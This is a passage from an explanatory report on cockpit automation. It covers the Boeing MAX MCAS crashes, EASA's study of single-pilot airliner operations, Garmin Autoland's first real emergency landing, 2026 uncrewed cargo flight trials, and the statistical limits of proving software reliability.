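MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle keeps the aircraft in balance, or "trim". It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings. If the reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse this with a thumb switch on the control column, but MCAS started again if the reading was still high five seconds after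 the pilot released the switch.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Two flight computers took turns controlling MCAS, and each used the sensor on its own side. According to Code7700, Albright's website, stall protection on many other aircraft compares two sensors and stops pushing the nose down if they disagree.

Boeing's assumptions about pilots made the single sensor seem acceptable. Manufacturers classify failures by their consequences, and more serious failures require more reliable systems. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to respond within three seconds, an assumption that FAA guidance allowed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, who found that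 this assumption was wrong. Boeing had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator.

Boeing had a warning from a simulator test in 2012. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in that test and had judged the result catastrophic.

Pilots had not heard of MCAS and could not prepare for it, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which kept the system out of manuals and training material.

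### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft's speed and altitude displays had shown faults since 26 October 2018, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. Mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor two days later, but the replacement read about 21 degrees too high.

On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew eventually turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand. Their written report left out much of what had happened, so the mechanics did not find the cause.

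Another crew took off in the same aircraft on the morning of 29 October. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column from the moment the nose lifted, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it with the thumb switch more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook. The captain then handed over control, and the first officer's corrections were too short to offset MCAS. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

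The KNKT found that this crew and the previous one had each taken about eight seconds to respond, instead of three. MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees in eight. The investigators also criticised the crew's coordination and the airline's maintenance. AVweb's *Lion Air* attributes the pilots' difficulty to gaps in training and too many alerts at once.

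### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise a false activation and reminded pilots to use the cut-out switches. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right sensor read about 15. MCAS activated after the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disconnected. The crew turned off the electric trim about 35 seconds later, after the second activation. This was the recommended response, and it stopped MCAS.

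But the nose was still trimmed down, and the engines were still close to take-off power. The aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum operating speed, and the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. About two and a half minutes after cutting off the trim, the crew turned it back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. It hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

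In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US and French agencies agreed about MCAS's role, but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew, who had not reduced engine power. Both points can be right. The crew might have been able to turn the trim wheel if they had slowed the aircraft, but a faulty sensor should not have made their survival depend on doing so.

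### How the two systems differ

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA let it return in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. World of Aviation and GlobalSpec quote Boeing's description of the main changes, which bring the system much closer to Auto GCAS:

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Navigation data, aircraft performance and stored terrain | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors, only if they agree |
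| Repetition | One recovery, then returns control | Repeats while the reading stays high | One activation per high reading |
| Limit | Roll upright and a pull of about 5 g | 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilot can overcome |
| How the pilot stops it | Ends the recovery at any time | Pauses it with the thumb switch or cuts off all electric trim | Pulls back on the control column |
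| What pilots know | Training, and arrows that show when it is about to act | Not in the manuals | In the manuals, with simulator training |

The most revealing difference is how each system responds to the pilot's actions. Auto GCAS acts only after the pilot has failed to respond to an obvious danger. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, which was strong evidence that something was wrong with it, but each correction only restarted the five-second wait before MCAS could act again.

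The two systems also differ in which kind of mistake does more harm. If Auto GCAS fails to act when it should, the pilot will probably die, whereas a needless recovery is usually just an interruption. A false activation of MCAS could bring the aircraft down, whereas without MCAS a pilot would have had to handle the aircraft more carefully in conditions that airline flights seldom meet. MCAS therefore needed much stronger evidence than Auto GCAS before acting, but it had less. Airliners rarely come close to a stall, so a high angle-of-attack reading may well come from a broken sensor.

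A second sensor greatly improves these odds. If each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. The real rate is higher because a single cause, such as ice or a maintenance error, can disable both. In both crashes, though, the other sensor was working, and comparing the two would have prevented the system from activating.

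All the differences favour Auto GCAS, so the two systems' overall safety records cannot show how much each difference mattered. The individual flights are more informative. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash had never heard of MCAS and still landed safely, with a third pilot's help. The Ethiopian crew had received the warning about false activations and used the cut-out switches, and they still crashed. Telling pilots about MCAS was necessary, but it could not make up for the system's reliance on a single sensor and a correction that took more strength than the pilots had.

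### What passengers did

While the MAX was grounded, passengers had no chance to avoid it, so surveys could measure only what they expected to do. In a May 2019 survey by the bank Barclays, 44% of flyers said they would wait at least a year after the MAX returned to service before boarding one. Boeing's own research that December found that 40% of regular flyers were unwilling to fly on it, The New York Times reported.

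The aircraft returned to US passenger service on 29 December 2020. American Airlines and others let worried customers change flights without charge. The effect on bookings is hard to isolate, because the pandemic had emptied most aircraft and airlines do not normally publish bookings by model. Many passengers also don't know which model they are booking. Airlines evidently did not expect a lasting boycott. Ryanair, Europe's largest low-cost carrier, ordered 75 more in December 2020.

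Distrust returned quickly after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The travel website Kayak, which lets customers filter out the model, said use of the filter rose 15-fold, though the starting level was low and the figure counts searches rather than bookings. The panel came off because bolts were missing, not because of MCAS or any other automation.

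## Flying airliners with one pilot: the European safety study

Auto GCAS can pull an F-16 out of a dive if its pilot faints, but on an airliner the other pilot takes over. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed automating part of that second pilot's job so that one pilot could fly alone for some or all of a flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates flying in the EU, commissioned a study of the proposal. To meet the study's standard, an "equivalent level of safety", flights with one pilot at the controls must be at least as safe as flights with two. In June 2025, EASA concluded that the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpits.

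### The two proposals

In "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. In "single-pilot operations" (SiPO), the aircraft carries only one pilot.

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and every commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Very long flights therefore carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone during cruise, two might be enough for these flights.

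Pilots already fly alone for short periods. While one flies, the other may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. The manufacturers' proposal would extend the time alone to between 120 and 150 minutes.

Flying alone from take-off to landing is a much larger step. In *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) conclude that the rules for small single-pilot aircraft cannot be applied unchanged to airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft. A flight attendant could train as a backup pilot but would have to keep practising, and a cargo airline would have to add a person to the flight. If a pilot on the ground helped one flight throughout, the airline would need as many pilots as before. If that pilot instead supervised several flights and stepped in when needed,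 safety would depend on the control link and on the pilot taking over an unfamiliar situation, as the Reaper crew in Nevada did shortly before their crash.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with one pilot must in practice be able to fly and land by itself, because the pilot could collapse at any time. The pilot would then mostly monitor the automation and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about.

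### How the researchers assessed the risk

Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres did most of the work for *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). They first described what two pilots do in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine fire. Then they went through the same situations with one pilot asleep and looked for anything that would replace that pilot. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

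The study concluded that nobody has shown one pilot in cruise to be as safe as two. This is weaker than a finding that flights with one pilot in cruise would crash more often, and the study did not estimate an accident rate for either arrangement.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In September 2024, nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report the results in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. The captain left the cockpit near the start of each flight, and the copilot flew alone until deciding to call the captain back. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. To imitate the time a person needs to wake up, they had to wait 15 minutes after the call before acting or joining in decisions.

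Nine copilots faced the same scenario on a flight to Buenos Aires. A passenger fell ill, seemed to improve and then had a heart attack. Strong winds meanwhile closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. Four copilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, while the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. The copilots' median rating of their mental workload while alone was only 3 out of 10.

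On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system failed about ten minutes after the captain left, and another failed as the captain sat down again. The median workload rating rose to 7.9. Copilots differed widely in how demanding they found the same failures, with two giving the maximum rating of 10 and two giving 0.

All nine copilots switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, but some made other mistakes. One set course for Lisbon and didn't notice that the airport had closed until he went over the decision with the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because an alarm sounded. In eight of the 18 flights, the copilot began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later chose a different airport.

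Having two pilots did not guarantee a good decision. After the double hydraulic failure, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting reverse thrust, which still worked. By that calculation nearby runways were too short, which favoured London, about an hour further away. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose. The captain was already back in his seat, so if it was a mistake, both pilots missed it.

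The 15-minute wait also failed. The captain started helping too early in 11 of the 18 flights, and several pilots called the rule artificial. A captain who sees a colleague struggling with an emergency is unlikely to wait, so a safety case cannot depend on the rule being followed.

No crew flew these emergencies with both pilots present from the start. The experiment therefore shows mistakes a lone pilot can make, but not how many of them two pilots would also have made.

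### Waking up to an engine fire

People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment to measure its effect on a crew, in which copilots actually slept in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig while the captain flew alone.

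Five crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two of the copilots had their full rest period and slept for an average of 99 minutes. The researchers cut the other three copilots' rest short after 67 minutes by announcing that the destination airport had closed, and started an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after the copilot's rest ended.

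| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) | Copilot woken early (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took almost the same time in both groups. Clearing the warning, which is not urgent, took longer mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. But one of the three copilots woken early judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work. With so few crews, the true share of copilots woken early who would judge themselves unfit could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

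The test may also have been too easy. Among the copilots woken early, those whose sleep the researchers could measure woke from light sleep, which causes less grogginess, or sleep inertia, than deep sleep. Fischer and colleagues note that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, but they did not analyse the crews' decisions about where to land.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that, in an emergency, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. The experiment's rules barred coffee and food, which pilots normally use to stay alert. The study also had no comparison flight with both pilots awake throughout, so the early start may have caused much of the fatigue.

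Fischer and colleagues planned for ten crews to visit twice, but in ten months of recruiting they found only five, who came once each. They suggest that the political sensitivity of the subject was one reason they fell short. With so little data, they made no statistical comparison.

### What the second pilot does

A pilot can lose the ability to fly suddenly, as in a heart attack, or gradually and without realising it. For *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (2024), Roelen, Simons and colleagues surveyed pilots across Europe. The answers imply that pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure is rough, because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation and the answers probably include severe tiredness. Sudden and complete incapacitation is far rarer. Zon and Roelen put its probability at about one in a million, presumably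 per flight hour, for pilots aged 55 to 65.

The other pilot is good at detecting both. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweating or an illogical action, and can ask questions. Cameras and eye trackers pick up some of these signs, but the researchers found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. Software could watch for odd commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long stretches of a cruise. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have none.

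Aviation doctors use a "1% rule" that shows how much safety the second pilot adds. It allows an airline pilot a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million per hour. Suppose a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a collapse could cause a crash, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in 100. The risk of a crash from this cause is then:

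(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

With one pilot and no automatic landing, every collapse would end in a crash, and the risk would be 1,000 times as high. To offset that increase, automation would have to detect the collapse and land safely in 99.9% of cases.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US data for 1980 to 1989 in which 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Accident records may omit charter pilots who recovered in time, so the real difference may be smaller.

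Cross-checking is harder to replace. The other pilot can question any decision, including one the aircraft's designers didn't foresee, as the captain did over Lisbon. Zon and Roelen expect automation to check some predictable tasks, but found no existing technology or procedure that makes up for losing the second pilot's checks. Pilots who check their own work are likely to repeat the same mistake, an extreme case of the shared errors discussed in the first section.

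Some hazards come from having the second pilot asleep outside the cockpit. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. A hijacker or violent passenger might block the way back to the cockpit. The pilot flying cannot leave for the toilet, although healthy pilots go about every two hours on average. If the need became urgent, that pilot would have to leave before the other was fully awake.

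### What each side wants

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that, with further systems, new procedures and training, one pilot can manage a quiet cruise. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said such an aircraft should detect drowsiness and incapacitation, reduce workload, help the pilot deal with failures and allow a safe toilet break. The partners in an EU-funded project listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, add that growing air travel is increasing the demand for pilots.

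Manufacturers also have a commercial interest, because an airliner that needs fewer pilots is worth more to an airline. Zon and Roelen do not expect airlines to need fewer pilots unless regulators also relax the limits on how long a crew may work. Relaxing them would create a new danger, because some flights could then legally reach their destination only if each pilot had slept on the way. Waking the resting pilot early might force the crew to land somewhere else, and pilots in the A350 experiment feared that this would make the pilot on duty hesitate to call for help.

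The pilots' unions base much of their public case on medicine. Simons (2025), a paper in an aerospace medicine journal, warns that a lone pilot who suddenly loses consciousness may be unable to wake the other pilot in time. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, repeats the warning in almost the same words, so the two count as one argument rather than independent support for each other. Simons also worked on EASA's study. The warning applies to aircraft that cannot reliably detect the collapse and sound an alarm, so both texts require such a system.

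The unions' members would lose work if long flights needed fewer pilots, and the manufacturers also have a stake in the outcome. Both sides' claims therefore deserve careful examination, but the hazards the unions describe are real. Both had access to the researchers through the project's consultation group, which included Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two pilots' federations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*). The public had less access, because EASA considered the subject sensitive and kept the project away from conferences and social media. Only 28 people attended the final event, which the organisers had planned as public but then restricted.

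### Did the study judge the wrong cockpit?

A supporter of the proposals could object, with some justification, that the researchers tested today's aircraft, whereas the manufacturers want to fly a better one with a single pilot. EASA's conclusion takes "the current cockpit design" as its reference. The A350 simulator had no system to detect incapacitation. Crews also had to enter the hydraulic failures by hand when calculating their landing distance, and a better link between the failure data and the calculation would remove this source of error.

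But Zon and Roelen did take planned features into account, assuming that the new aircraft would follow collision warnings automatically and start an emergency descent by itself if the cabin lost pressure. They also reviewed the available methods of detecting incapacitation and found none as good as a colleague. They could not judge the manufacturers' own designs because the manufacturers had not shared the details. An undisclosed system cannot count in favour of the proposal under a test that requires proof of equal safety.

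Some of the problems would also remain in any cockpit. A sleeping pilot would take just as long to wake up, even though better automation can allow more time to recover. The objection therefore limits how far into the future the conclusion applies, but it isn't a reason to allow one pilot now.

### The "smart cockpit" and the rules

EASA wants manufacturers to develop what it calls a smart cockpit and use it with two pilots first. It would have:

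- functions that reduce the pilots' workload
- monitoring of the crew's performance and alertness, and detection of incapacitation
- protection against security threats

EASA would consider flights with fewer pilots only after these systems had proved beneficial on normal flights. This order makes sense because the second pilot can check whether an alarm about the first was right. But normal flights would supply too little evidence about sudden collapses. A system would have to detect about 3,000 collapses in a row for engineers to have 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000. At one collapse per million flight hours, that would take 3 billion hours, so engineers would have to rely on staged collapses instead. Subtle cases would be much easier to study, since 3,000 would occur in 1.5 million hours at the rate in the pilot survey.

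The study did not surprise the regulator. Gilbert points out in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA's safety plan of January 2025 had already called for changes to the cockpit. EASA still aims to allow one pilot in cruise under its formal rulemaking task, but it sets no date in the task description, and its current work concentrates on new technology for two pilots. In 2026 European airliners still need two pilots at the controls.

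### The King Air that landed itself

Some small aircraft can already land without their pilot. Garmin's Autoland system starts when someone on board presses a button. It can also start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot cannot fly, for example if nobody responds after the cabin loses pressure. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say it is unclear how such systems determine that a pilot cannot fly.

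Once active, Autoland chooses an airport by comparing distance, runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. It flies there, announces the emergency over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch Autoland off and take back control. Drones have landed automatically for years, but their crews normally choose the runway.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a King Air, a small twin-turboprop aircraft, near Denver, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland started automatically. The pilots were conscious throughout, although automated voice messages informed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. They chose to leave Autoland on because they were in icing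 conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

The flight shows that a computer can take a small aircraft from an emergency at altitude to a stop on a runway, but one success cannot show how reliably. The detection was wrong because low cabin pressure is good evidence that a pilot is losing consciousness only if the pilot is not wearing a mask. On a light aircraft, as with Auto GCAS, a needless activation does far less harm than a missed one, so designers should set Autoland to activate on fairly weak evidence.

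In an airliner with two pilots, the second pilot is already a better detector of incapacitation, and taking control from a healthy crew could put hundreds of people at risk. Autoland would also not help if a pilot collapsed during take-off, when there is no time to diagnose the problem. A confused pilot is even harder to protect against, because the off switch that lets a healthy pilot cancel a false alarm would also let a confused one cancel the rescue. Removing the switch would recreate the worst feature of MCAS.

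US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot final authority over how it flies. The Colorado pilots could have switched Autoland off, so the landing was their decision and they remained responsible for it. If both had been unconscious, responsibility for a bad choice of runway would have shifted towards the companies that built, installed and maintained the system, and towards the regulator that approved it.

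Garmin's engineers had written the radio message in advance and stated as fact their guess that the pilots would be incapacitated. Controllers therefore had to plan for an aircraft that nobody on board could fly, although the two pilots knew they could fly it. It would have been accurate to announce that Autoland was flying the aircraft and that the pilots might be incapacitated, and controllers could still have cleared the runway.

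## Uncrewed cargo aircraft and the proof they would need

The King Air that landed itself in Colorado had two pilots on board who could have taken over at any time. In 2026, companies in the United States flew small cargo aircraft whose computers handled everything from taxiing to landing, in at least one case with nobody on board. These demonstration flights showed that the aircraft can fly without a pilot operating the controls, but it takes far more flying to show that they are safe enough for routine service.

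### Who was in control

Elroy Air, a Californian start-up, flew its Chaparral for a week in late August at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana. The hybrid-electric aircraft takes off vertically and can carry more than 500 pounds. Popa (2026), in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*, reports that it carried spare parts, medical supplies and water over houses with nobody on board, while air traffic controllers handled it alongside other aircraft.

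Elroy calls the flights autonomous, whereas the FAA (2026) calls the aircraft remotely piloted. Both can be right, because a computer can steer while a person on the ground supervises and remains responsible. According to AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026), the company declined to say how many flights there were, how long they were or whether the aircraft went beyond its operators' sight. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate from that week, even if nothing went wrong.

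In September Joby Aviation, better known for its electric air taxi, sent a converted Cessna Caravan from California to the coast of North Carolina. The Caravan is a single-engine turboprop that many small cargo carriers use. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) states that the aircraft covered 3,199 miles "with zero control inputs from its onboard safety pilot". Komando (2026), in *Look, Ma, no pilot*, incorrectly wrote that there was no pilot on board.

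The same confusion had arisen a year earlier, when Joby's Caravan flew over Hawaii and the Pacific during a military exercise. General Aviation News ran the headline *Caravan flies 7,000 miles without a pilot* (2025), but the article mentions a safety pilot, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* confirms that one was on every flight.

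Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that a remote pilot on the ground is the pilot in command, supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic controllers. During the crossing, remote pilots worked from California and an air force base in South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles from the aircraft. Joby says the aircraft, a Caravan, rerouted around thunderstorms in real time, but a remote pilot may have chosen the new routes, since updating the flight plan is part of the remote pilot's job.

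Reliable Robotics flew another modified Caravan at Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October. Its system taxis, takes off, navigates and lands under a remote pilot's supervision. The FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was on board or how long the flight lasted (Ryan, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, 2026). The company had flown a Caravan with nobody on board once before, for 12 minutes in November 2023, while a remote pilot watched from about 50 miles away (AIN, *Reliable Robotics Flies Caravan without Pilot on Board*, 2023).

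| Flight | On board | On the ground | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elroy Air, August 2026 | Nobody | Remote supervision | Flew the aircraft |
| Joby, September 2026 | Safety pilot | Remote pilot in command | Taxi, take-off, cruise and landing |
| Reliable Robotics, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Remote pilot | Taxi, take-off, cruise and landing |

In all three cases the machine had control and a person could override it. The remote pilots of these cargo aircraft have less to do than a Reaper crew, so Bainbridge's warning about people who only monitor applies more strongly to them.

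### The trial programme and the rules

The three flights were part of the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP) or of a tour linked to it. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, but the programme also accepts other aircraft, such as the Caravan. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Future of Aviation Is Here* (2026), the government selected eight projects covering 26 states on 9 March 2026. Some of the aircraft have ordinary pilots on board.

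Normally a company must certify an aircraft before selling flights on it. For three years, the programme relaxes some restrictions on aircraft that are not yet certified so that the FAA can study them in real operations, according to FLYING's *Elroy Air’s Autonomous Chaparral Delivers Lunch on A-to-B Flight*. The FAA will use the results to find gaps in its procedures and write new rules. An aircraft's participation therefore does not mean that the FAA has found it safe enough to fly without a pilot.

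The general US rules for drones cover much smaller aircraft. Since 2016, a regulation called Part 107 has allowed commercial drones of up to 55 pounds to fly within their operator's sight. Flights beyond the operator's sight need individual permission. In November 2026, for example, the FAA authorised the company Skyways to fly a drone from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

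A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026). The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. The rule was still under government review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Part 108 would not cover a Caravan, which weighs more than 8,000 pounds fully loaded and cruises thousands of feet up.

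The most contentious part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A pilot can hardly give way to a small drone too far off to see, so in practice the rule would push owners of older aircraft to buy a transmitter. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

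For larger aircraft, the ICAO Council has adopted standards for international remotely piloted flights, including the certificate an operator needs. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gives 26 November 2026 as the date they start to apply. Airworthiness standards for the aircraft and their ground stations apply from the same day. According to Freight News, countries can use these to certify aircraft for international cargo and for aerial work such as surveying, but passenger aircraft must wait for later rules.

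Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO has not finished its standards for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, for control-link procedures, or for integrating remotely piloted aircraft into air traffic control and airports. A company could therefore have certificates for both its aircraft and itself but still have no internationally agreed way to fly among ordinary traffic.

### What a flight without failures proves

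Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability that it gets through *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record, not an estimate of the actual rate.

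In 2025, Joby's Caravan covered about 7,000 miles in about 40 hours. At that pace, the 3,199-mile crossing would have taken about 18 hours. If a failure means the safety pilot having to take the controls, 18 hours without one shows only that failures happen less often than about once every six hours. The landings are weaker evidence, because with four stops on the route and no failures, the failure rate per landing could be as high as 53%.

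We need not assume the system is that bad, because it had flown before. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours in total. If safety pilots never had to intervene on any of those flights, which Joby does not claim, the upper bound on the system's failure rate would be one failure in about 270 hours.

| Flying without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
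|---|---|---|
| Joby's crossing | About 18 | 1 in 6 hours |
| All of the Caravan's automated flights, if none failed | 800 | 1 in 270 hours |
| The Reaper fleet's first 1.14 million hours, if none had failed | 1,139,063 | 1 in 380,000 hours |
| Flying needed to meet the airliner target | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

The Reaper row is hypothetical, because the fleet had about 40 Class A mishaps in those early hours, or 3.5 per 100,000. It shows that even a flawless record over more than a million hours would fall short of the airliner target by a factor of about 2,600.

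The target of one in a billion flight hours applies separately to each kind of catastrophic equipment failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives a rate of one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate by 100 to get one in a billion for each. A whole aircraft may therefore crash more often than once in a billion hours and still meet the rule.

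One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 342,000 years to log three billion hours. Elroy says it has preliminary agreements for more than 1,400 Chaparrals. If customers bought them all and flew each for 1,000 hours a year, the fleet would take more than 2,100 years to reach that total.

One could fairly object that no human pilot meets such a target either, and that a computer should only have to do as well as the pilot it replaces. Accident rates for whole flights allow this comparison, and measuring them takes much less flying. The Reaper's lifetime rate is 2.3 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, which is lower than its early rate. To show with 95% confidence that an uncrewed freighter crashes no more often than that, a company would need about 130,000 hours without a crash. That is about 160 times as much as Joby's Caravan has flown, but a fleet of 100 aircraft could do it in little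 more than a year.

Even then, a good aircraft could easily fail the test. An aircraft twice as safe as the Reaper would crash 1.5 times on average in 130,000 hours and would have only a 22% chance of not crashing at all. After one crash, the upper bound on the crash rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 206,000 hours in total. Regulators who demand proof by statistics alone will therefore turn away many systems that are better than people, at least at first.

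The formula also assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. Hours flown in clear desert air are little evidence of how an aircraft will fly with ice on its wings. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever engineers change the software in a way that could affect safety. Simulators can add hours cheaply, but they can test only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

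Safety pilots' interventions, lost control links and unexpected manoeuvres are useful evidence too, and they happen much more often than crashes, so a few hundred flight hours can reveal a good deal about them. If the trial programme recorded every intervention and what would probably have happened without it, regulators could find weaknesses long before anyone had enough hours to measure a crash rate. The flight or mile counts that companies like to announce are much less useful for finding weaknesses.

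### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. The hours in the table are the simplest part of their argument. They also considered two ways around the problem.

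One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to extrapolate from shorter tests. Engineers test a program, fix each error they find and record how long it takes for the next one to appear. As the gaps lengthen, a mathematical "reliability growth" model predicts the failure rate of the finished program. But the errors that remain are the ones that appear most rarely. A test lasting thousands of hours provides no direct evidence about errors that appear once in a hundred million hours, so the prediction depends on the model staying accurate far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli found that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing.

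The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If only 1% of one version's failures also occur in the other, both fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. Showing by experiment that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the method was meant to save.

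The argument is only about the limits of what tests can prove. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours even if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest.

### What regulators rely on instead

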